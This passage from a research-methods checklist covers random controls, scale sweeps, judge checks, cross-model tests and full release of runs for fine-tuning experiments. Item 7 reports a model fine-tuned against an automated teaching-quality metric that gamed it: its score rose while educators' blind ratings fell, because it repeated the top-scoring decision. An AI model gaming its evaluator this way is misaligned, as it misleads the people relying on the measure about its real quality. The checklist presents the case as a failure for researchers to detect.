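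5. Run matched random controls, selected in the same way as the learned direction, to catch an effect that any disturbance would have had. When the claim is that fine-tuning created a mechanism, run the same test on the original model too. Chen and colleagues found that disrupting features specific to the fine-tuned model's graph had 12 times the average effect of disrupting random ones. But relative to features specific to the original model's graph, they mattered less in the fine-tuned model than in the original, so the authors dropped the word "rewiring".

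6. Sweep the scale in both directions, for the learned perturbation and the controls, and measure fluency and general ability at each value. This detects an effect that exists only at one lucky setting or only once the text is breaking down.

7. Check the judge. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, fine-tuned a language model to score higher on an automated measure of teaching quality. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, while blind ratings by trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The measure scored each teaching decision separately, and the model had learned to repeat the best-scoring one. Blind human ratings of a sample can expose this kind of failure. A second automated judge helps less if it has the same blind spot.

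8. Try other models. A saved ΔW may work on a close relative of the original model, but an unrelated one needs a new search. Success suggests that the method doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. Failure narrows the claim without refuting the original result.

9. Release the adapters, seeds, prompts, outputs and code, with the type of GPU and the failed runs. Others can then detect mistakes and selective reporting. In one of Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth's comparisons, a single run out of eight diverged, and the measured advantage was 15.17 points. At a learning rate that had done equally well in validation, it was 3.58. They kept the bad run in the results and explained what it had done, so readers can see that most of the 15 points may come from one failure.
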